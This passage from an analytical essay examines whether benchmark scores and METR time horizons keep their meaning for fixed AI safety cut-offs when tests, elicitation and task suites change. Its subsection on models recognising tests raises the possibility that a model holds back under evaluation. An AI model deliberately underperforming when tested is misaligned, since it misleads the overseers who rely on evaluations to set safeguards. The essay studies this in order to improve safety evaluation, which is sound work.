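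The most direct check would compare old and new models of equal ability, but this is hard to do. Xiao and Cheng first tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark during training with models that could not. In one collection of results, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no models in the second group. In a larger collection, the second group's models were few, old and weak, so almost none could be matched with models of similar ability in the first group. On one mathematics benchmark, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.7 or −0.8 depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark for which the two groups overlapped in ability. A developer checking a cut-off across generations needs the same overlap, which it might get by testing small new models alongside large old ones.

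Newer models may have an advantage even if nobody has leaked the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of methods that use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, which they don't regard as cheating. Newer models appear to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of training compute, but according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the advantage disappears after an adjustment for this kind of training. Whether it breaks invariance depends on what the test is for. If practising exam questions only makes a model better at exams, the same score represents less of the ability that matters. But a higher score on hacking challenges is correct if practising them has made the model better at hacking.

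*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the estimated difficulty of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions remained fairly stable across 122 models when the analysts resampled the models or left out one developer at a time. This makes it less likely that one company's models distort the scale. But leaving out one developer would not reveal a change that affected a whole generation of models, because most of that generation would still be in the sample.

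Models' rankings on a test tend to be more stable than their scores. Sühr and colleagues cite work in which researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch. The models kept their ranking on the new versions, but their accuracy changed, in some cases by a lot. Sühr and colleagues call specific accuracy figures essentially meaningless. That is too strong for a cut-off if the change is regular enough to correct for, but it is a good reason to check a cut-off before carrying it over to a new version of a test. They also caution that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which is rarely true of models from rival companies.

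### From score to harm

Even if a developer solved all of this, so that 50% represented ability 2 in every model it tested, it still wouldn't know whether ability 2 is dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with its early threshold for self-replication, which it later judged too low.

Equal units don't supply the link between ability and risk either. Suppose a novice's chance of completing an attack with a model's help is 1% at ability 1, 2% at ability 2 and 20% at ability 3. The steps in ability are equal, but the second adds eighteen times as much risk as the first. A fixed cut-off only requires the developer to know that the risk is acceptable up to the cut-off, not how fast it grows beyond it.

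The link between ability and harm can change while the ability and the test stay the same. Defenders may get better at stopping an attack, or a model may become so cheap that many more people can use it. Two equally capable models can also differ in how much harm they make likely, for instance if one refuses most dangerous requests and anyone can download and modify the other.

A score can't predict harm if it changes for irrelevant reasons. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two checks: whether a model gives the same results when testers repeat a prompt, and whether it still does when they change details that shouldn't matter. A benchmark that fails these checks will not predict behaviour even inside the test environment. Passing them is a much weaker result than showing a link to harm, because a model can answer a quiz the same way a hundred times even if its answers have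 no bearing on real attacks.

### What each claim requires

People make several kinds of claim about where a model stands, and the claims need different things from the scale.

| Claim | Invariance | Equal units | Link from score to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model X is above the line" | Yes, at the line, between X and whatever the developer used to set it | No | Only if the line is supposed to mark danger |
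| "Model X is close to the line" | Yes, over the distance between X and the line | Yes, or some other stated standard of closeness | Only if "close" is supposed to mean nearly dangerous |
| "Models are improving twice as fast as before" | Yes, across all the models in both periods | Yes | No, unless the speed is supposed to mark danger |
| "Model X is stronger than model Y" | Yes, but only between X and Y | No | No |

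The claim most likely to go unexamined is that a model is "close" to a cut-off. On an ordinal scale, 45% is below 50%, but the distance between them is undefined. If two models are both below the cut-off, the one with the higher score is closer to it under any rescaling that preserves order. If one is above and the other below, deciding which is closer requires a scale with equal units. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer was also a claim about closeness, though measured in effective compute rather than benchmark points.

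Saying that AI is improving "twice as fast" compares two differences, like comparing two rises in temperature, so it needs only an interval scale. Calling a model "twice as capable" also requires a true zero of ability, which no benchmark provides. A score of zero usually means only that the tasks were too hard.

### What is the ability?

Every row of the table assumes that the score represents some ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators should state their theory of that ability before they interpret a score. Most benchmarks report the average number of correct answers, which implicitly treats every question as equally informative and every error as random noise. Item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the logistic example, assumes instead that a hidden ability produces the answers. Two AI models with the same average can then have different estimated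 abilities if they fail on different questions. Another family of statistical models treats capability as a list of separate skills that a test-taker either has or lacks.

How a test suite combines its scores matters when a dangerous project has several stages. Suppose a project involves three skills, and a suite tests each with 20 questions. One model answers everything correctly for two of the skills and nothing for the third. Another gets about two thirds right on each. Both average roughly 67%. If the project needs all three skills, the first model can't complete it, whereas the second might with enough attempts. If any one skill is enough, the first model is the greater worry. A cut-off on the average can't distinguish the two models in either case.

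Jo and Wilson also point out that language models make systematic errors, whereas theories built for people assume random ones. A model's performance can shift with the wording of a question, its settings or the surrounding conversation, and most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. In their experiments, reported performance depended strongly on which theory the evaluator assumed. They think no single theory is best, and recommend that evaluators publish their assumptions on a standard card. This would add little work for a developer with a safety framework, because a threshold that describes what a novice could do with a model already contains part of a theory. The developer would have to add how its test tasks combine into that ability.

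A single score can also hide a change in the mix of abilities. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, and use this imbalance to argue that invariance can't be assumed between models with different training. In a simple average over all questions, a ten-point improvement in law raises the score as much as a 58-point improvement in chemistry. If a developer used the overall score as a warning about chemical weapons, extra legal training could trigger the warning.

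How much this matters depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and technology subjects and ability in the rest. A single score therefore loses little information if the aim is a rough ranking. But someone who picked the top 50 models by total score for work that needed heavy reasoning would miss about 22% of the models that did best on the science and technology questions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also addresses the problem that two models with similar overall performance may do well on different groups of questions. It gives each model and question a position in a shared space to represent which models do well on which questions.

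Joel Michell, a psychologist and historian of measurement, makes the more basic objection that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence are quantities when they ought to test whether they are. Length is a quantity because people can lay rods end to end and check that the lengths add up. There is no obvious equivalent for reasoning ability. The logistic formula subtracts difficulty from ability, which presupposes that both are quantities, and a good fit to test results does not prove that they are. One member of the British committee similarly complained that laws of sensation were meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add sensations. Stevens's broad definition of measurement let psychologists carry on without explaining this.

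Measurement theorists have replied that an attribute can be shown to be a quantity without physical addition. The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* accepts that the classical models of physical measurement mostly don't suit psychology, but rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Researchers can instead work out what pattern a quantity would produce in observations, and then look for it. For example, the Rasch model, the simplest version of the logistic model, predicts that if one task is harder than another for one AI model, it is harder for every AI model. Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, holds that Rasch's method deliberately builds an interval scale out of qualitative observations. Benchmarks often don't meet the method's conditions, as the evidence of differential item functioning shows. When they do, the scale has equal units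 of success on tasks of that kind, but whether those units are also equal amounts of the ability to cause harm remains open.

Developers can use a fixed cut-off without settling much of this dispute. Michell's objection applies to claims about distance and speed, which require ability to be a quantity, but a cut-off requires only that models can be reliably ranked. Even a reliable ranking may not exist when a threshold covers several skills. If one model is better at chemistry and another at planning, neither is more capable overall until someone decides how much each skill counts. A developer can avoid that decision by setting a separate cut-off for each skill and stating which combinations would be dangerous, but it then needs more tests, and each cut-off has to keep its meaning.

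## Does a score keep its meaning when elicitation changes?

A model's score on a hacking challenge or programming task also depends on the scaffold that runs it, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the computing budget for each attempt. Costa writes the score as a function of the model, test version, protocol, budget, judge and date. If a developer changes the protocol or budget but keeps its old cut-off, it may be applying that cut-off to a different ability.

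A change in elicitation does less harm if it helps all models equally. The ranking then stays the same, but the old cut-off becomes too low, just as when every model has memorised some of the questions. If a better scaffold adds twenty points to new models and nothing to old ones, the ranking also depends on the choice of scaffold, and no single correction to the cut-off works for both groups. In the formulas in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold that shifts every score equally adds no error to a ranking, but it does add error to a decision about whether a model exceeds a threshold.

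### Computing budget

Testers usually limit the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model can read and write. A higher limit gives the model more time to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. If testers count a task as solved once the model has submitted a correct answer, a higher limit can raise the score but can't lower it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this effect under controlled conditions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team ran three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks using the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. In five of those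 attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct. The team recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best result, so they could work out its score at any smaller budget.

Gains from larger token budgets varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the team used only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, gained only 0.3 points, and two software engineering benchmarks gained 0.3 and 1.3. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets on those benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*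 reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

These gains varied widely across models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while using fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

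The difference between generations is clearest in cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month, with much larger token budgets than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both groups improved, but the newer models made better use of the extra budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were too small for precise success rates, and AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

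AISI later offered an explanation for why low token limits hide more of what newer models can do. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and older models would mostly have failed those anyway. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models had an 80% chance of completing. This "time horizon" was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show the most they could do.

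A larger token budget does not always improve a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive investigations. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, the model often used the extra tokens on more database queries after it had missed the crucial clue, and the runs that used the most tokens did not necessarily score best. A developer therefore can't take a correction for token budget from one benchmark and apply it to another.

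### Attempts and feedback

Extra attempts also raise scores, but they tend to help older models more, partly because a higher starting score leaves less room to improve. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 89% of the time, a gain of 69 points. A model that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. On all five benchmarks the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models, though six models are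 too few to establish a trend. A tester who allows many short attempts will therefore tend to see a smaller gap between generations than one who allows a single long attempt.

A test may also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. This raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it did not. Whether to give this feedback should depend on the threat. Feedback is realistic for hacking, because someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked. It is less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning, where nobody is available to mark the answers.

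McFadyen and colleagues scored models on their best answer even when there was no feedback, although a real user would not know which one that was. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Scaffolds and tools

Testers have long known that scaffolds affect scores. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that results on certain tasks varied much more with elicitation than with model version. The newer experiments show how much one model's score can change, and whether stronger models are less sensitive to elicitation.

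In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model tried each question three times per scaffold. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before acting.

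On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the scaffold that has a planner, actor and rater. With ReAct, Opus was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (69%) and GPT-5.5 (76%), but with the second scaffold it was ahead of both (about 75% and 78%). These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, Opus scores about 70% with the second scaffold and stays behind the other two.

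Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold, again excluding the faulty attempts, fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. So the scaffold mattered most for Opus, the strongest of the three, on the harder questions, which are closest to its limits and matter most for a capability threshold.

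Some of the 28 points may come from differences in tools. Starace planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ran ReAct with its standard set, which had a web browser instead of the others' search tool and no text editor. A missing tool can only hold back a model that would have used it well, so there is no reason to expect tools to help all models equally. The effect of the tools can't be separated from the effect of the scaffold in Starace's data. However, Gemini's scores on the harder questions still differed by 11 points between the second and third scaffolds, which had identical tools.

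A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product clearly outperformed METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Opus's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR points out that people normally use these products interactively, whereas its tasks have no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering the user further help.

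Small differences between scaffolds can also be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating one of the runs with the same settings moved the score by 2 tasks.

Larger collections of results show that rankings of complete systems, each a model together with its scaffold, are much more stable than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used a subset of tasks to predict how systems would do on a whole benchmark. When the data behind the predictions didn't include a system's scaffold, the method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but the share of the variation in scores it explained fell from 90% to 65%. Ranking the models themselves is harder. Hardy and colleagues analysed nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks and estimated, on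 a scale from 0 to 1, how well the order of models survives a change of scaffold. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. They are rough because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the true value for the lowest could be as high as 0.58. Scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and for several their reliability was close to zero. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data can't support reliable absolute scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a cut-off on such a benchmark.

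### One model on both sides of a cut-off

AISI illustrates how a score can depend on the token budget with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a developer's cut-off were 20%, the model would be below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. AISI found that success on its tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds roughly 5.4 percentage points, and the model crosses the cut-off at about 14 million tokens. A framework that specifies the 20% cut-off but no budget therefore doesn't determine whether this model has crossed it.

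Which score the 20% threshold applies to depends on how the threshold was set. It may have been based on a threat model in which experts judged that a system able to solve a fifth of these tasks would seriously help attackers. In that case, 30% is the relevant score if attackers could afford the larger budget. They probably could, because at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

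But the 20% may instead be the score of an older model that the developer already considered safe, tested with 2 million tokens. The new model's 30% can't be compared with that score. If the older model also gains 25 points from the larger budget, it scores 45%, and the new model is still well below it. If it gains only 8, it scores 28%, and the new model has overtaken it despite being 15 points behind at the small budget. AISI's results suggest that older models usually gain less, but the developer can find out how much this one gains only by running it again with 50 million tokens.

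### Frozen or best available elicitation?

A developer can keep its elicitation fixed, giving every model the same scaffold, tools, attempts and budget as the first, or use the best elicitation available at the time of each test.

Freezing the elicitation method makes it much easier to attribute a change in score to the model, and it lets outsiders repeat the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used fixed scaffolds and token budgets when comparing models, as Costa describes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent test protocols when a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than one it already considers safe.

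The main objection is that a frozen test increasingly understates what new models can do. A budget that was ample for 2024 models may stop a 2026 model halfway through a task. Identical conditions can also favour one model over another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. Freezing either scaffold would have put one of the models at a disadvantage. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a large shared range, including when the results are used for safety thresholds. This removes much of the problem with small budgets, but it doesn't help if better scaffolds appear later.

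The case for using the best available elicitation is that attackers won't restrict themselves to an old scaffold. Under its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI aims to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair when a developer wants to rule out a capability. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit than a score at one budget, but it shows only the limit for that scaffold.

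Scores from the best available elicitation are hard to compare because the quality of the elicitation varies. If a model scores 40% and its successor 55%, the difference may come from the new model, a new scaffold or a more diligent team. Starace notes that, for its original paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the middle course METR now follows. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, runs the model six times on each task from a separate, larger set, and checks whether the token budget was sufficient. Although METR uses this procedure for every model, the test conditions still differ between models.

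If a threshold is about the model alone, the points gained from a better scaffold are measurement error. But most misuse thresholds are about what people could do with the model, and a better scaffold lets them do more. For those thresholds, the best available elicitation is the right basis for deciding on safeguards, even though it makes scores harder to compare. The developer then has to retest old models when scaffolds improve or tokens become much cheaper. A test that keeps elicitation fixed is still useful for measuring how much the models themselves have improved, and a developer can run both kinds of test.

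### When a model recognises a test

Both policies assume that a model tries equally hard whether or not it is being tested. That assumption is now less safe because newer models more often show signs of recognising a test. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum warned in general terms that developers may increasingly have to consider capabilities that could undermine the assessments.

If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its score describes what it does in tests, which may not be what it does in use. A high score still proves that the model can do the tasks, provided it did not cheat. A low score is weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older model that could not recognise tests, because the newer model may have held back. Giving both models the same scaffold and budget doesn't remove this problem, because the models differ in how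 they respond to those conditions. Recognition affects tests of honesty or caution more directly than tests of ability, because a model can pass them by behaving well only during the test.

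## What happens when a task suite is outgrown or replaced?

A developer that gives every model a good scaffold and plenty of tokens will still run out of hard tasks eventually. It then has to add longer tasks or build a new suite, and a cut-off chosen on the old tasks may represent a different ability on the new ones. METR's time horizon is an unusually well documented example, because METR publishes its data and has enlarged its suite twice. The measure also looks well suited to a changing set of tasks, because it expresses results in hours of human work. A developer could in principle set a cut-off at 8 hours and keep it whatever the suite contains. No framework described so far does this, though Anthropic's early warning based on two-to-eight-hour tasks came fairly close.

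### From passes and failures to hours

METR assigns each task a length *t*, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each AI model, it then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the logistic function from the earlier worked example and log is the natural logarithm. Task length takes the place of difficulty, and *h* takes the place of ability. On tasks of length *h* the difference is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make its observed passes and failures most probable.

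Values of 12 hours for *h* and 0.6 for β roughly match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. With these values, the model has a 96% chance of completing a 4-minute task, 82% for a 1-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, so people can't rely on it for every job that would take them less than 12 hours. The 12 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster.

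Until November 2026 the suite had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Of these, 157 came from HCAST, a larger collection of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and 5 came from RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. The other 66 were very short software tasks. The shortest task in the suite took a person about a second, and none took more than 30 hours.

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are more common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

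### Reaching the end of the suite

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is well beyond the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extending the fitted curve to task lengths METR had not tested.

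METR had already run into this problem with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model's time horizon. At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, horizons take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally. The intervals for earlier models extended about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models' results are correlated.

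Running the same tasks more often would barely narrow these intervals because models tend to pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were. METR therefore needs more tasks, and it is very expensive to build long ones and measure how long people take to do them.

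How much saturation matters depends on where the cut-off is. The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above 8 hours, so even the outgrown suite gave good evidence that the model had passed an 8-hour cut-off, but it couldn't show whether the model had passed a 24-hour one. For Opus 4.6, it couldn't show whether the model had passed either cut-off. A developer can therefore keep using a saturated suite if the cut-off is low enough, but the results won't show whether a model is just past the cut-off or far beyond it.

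### How much depends on the analysis

In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, METR published an analysis of how much its results depended on its statistical choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A curve that is too shallow tends to overstate a strong model's 50% horizon and understate a weak one's. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Because the error differed between generations, a developer could not have compensated for it by moving its cut-off once.

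METR also measured horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 would therefore exceed an 8-hour threshold on the full suite but not on the private tasks alone.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at this type of task, which involves optimising something such as a program's speed. If METR is right that the gain is real, the lower figure is no more accurate than the higher one. The suite contained a few tasks that suited this model, and near the top of the scale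 a few tasks can move a horizon by nearly five hours.

In a third experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than its real ones.

The shape of the logistic curve explains this. The curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, especially if its slope is steep. With a horizon of 9 hours and a slope of 0.95, the chance of failing a 2-minute task is about 0.5%. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, it is about 3%. Models occasionally fail easy tasks for odd reasons, and a failure that the curve makes nearly impossible counts heavily against the fit, so the best fit has a shallower slope. A shallower curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks, and because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it,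 it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the easy failures, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon moved in the opposite direction, almost doubling to more than 2 hours.

This is worse for a fixed cut-off than unequal units, because it puts models in the wrong order. If the cut-off were 10 hours, the real Opus 4.6 would be above it and the improved version below it. In the earlier worked example, changing the slope didn't move the cut-off, because the tasks were right at the cut-off. Here most of the tasks are far easier than the level METR is trying to measure, so the slope strongly affects the estimate. The problem is mostly confined to the upper end of the suite. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 fell substantially.

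One remedy is to use the same slope for every model. METR found that this predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the alternatives it compared. A shared slope would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, barely above an 8-hour cut-off.

METR was least sure about errors in the task lengths. It estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR added noise to the lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this suggested a horizon 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6. METR warned against reading much into the exact figure, because a similar amount of added noise sometimes had no effect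 and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Most of these variations stay within the published confidence intervals, so METR's analysis doesn't show that the intervals were misleading. But a developer with a fixed cut-off has to decide whether a model is above or below it, and reasonable analysts could put Opus 4.6 on either side of 8 hours.

### Are longer tasks harder?

The time horizon depends on how well the time a task takes humans indicates its difficulty for an AI model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this using 26 AI models' results on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from how the models did on it, and replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve.

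Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range the relationship is close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on task families left out of the fitting, it predicted better on average than the straight line on all twelve measures. Estimated horizons changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed.

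For a fixed cut-off, the flat stretch matters mainly if the cut-off falls within it. A small improvement in ability there can raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. A 10-minute cut-off would therefore separate models of almost the same ability, and a slight error in measuring ability would put many of them on the wrong side. An 8-hour cut-off is on a steeper part of the curve, where the same error would misplace fewer models.

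Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. They think this is because the flat stretch is short and METR's fit uses each model's results on all the tasks. The published figures may therefore work better as a general scale of software ability, labelled in hours, than as a literal guide to which tasks a model can do. If so, they are better suited to ranking models or following a trend than to setting a cut-off at 8 hours because of what a person can do in that time.

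The straight line may also fail to fit tasks longer than 30 hours, which the old suite did not include. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks follow it. If tasks of 40 to 100 hours were all about equally hard for AI models, a small gain in ability could more than double a model's horizon, and a method that assumes a straight line would not show that the assumption had failed.

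### Joining old tasks to new ones

METR published a larger task suite on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks, labelled TH2, include some that would take people far longer than anything in the old suite and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has appendices on estimating task difficulty, on checking the time horizon and on a modelling method called MCI.

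Any method has to link new tasks to old ones through something they share. That can be the time humans take, which puts every task on the same scale, or a group of AI models that have attempted both sets. METR's original formula uses only human time. METR fits it to each AI model separately, so one model's results never affect the estimate for another, and a new task enters the calculation only through how long it takes humans.

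This kind of join depends on accurate human times, and most of those in the new suite are estimates. Suppose researchers estimate that each task in a set would take a person 40 hours, when it would really take 20. A model that passes half of them would appear to have a 40-hour horizon, twice the true figure, and the upper part of the scale would no longer match the part that METR timed with real people. If the same models also attempt older tasks, their results can show how hard the new tasks are relative to the old ones, but not how long a person would take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, uses only models' results, so its scores are not in units of human time.

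The new tasks differ in kind as well as length. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. If a suite contains more of this work, a model's average can fall even though the model hasn't changed. To keep its old cut-off, a developer would have to report such tasks separately or work out how much the new mixture moves the cut-off.

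Differences between kinds of work can be far larger than any of the statistical corrections. METR had earlier found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Faisal also reports a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. An 8-hour cut-off therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the kind of task.

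### A steady rate and an uncertain level

The growth rate of horizons is much less sensitive to these problems than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

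The formula explains the contrast. Suppose METR's human times are all too long by the same factor *c*. Each *t* becomes *ct*, and the fit gives *ch* instead of *h*, because

log(*ch*) − log(*ct*) = log *h* − log *t*.

The predicted chances of success don't change, so the AI models' results would not reveal the error. Every horizon is too long by a factor of *c*, but the ratio between any two horizons is correct, and so is the time it takes for horizons to double.

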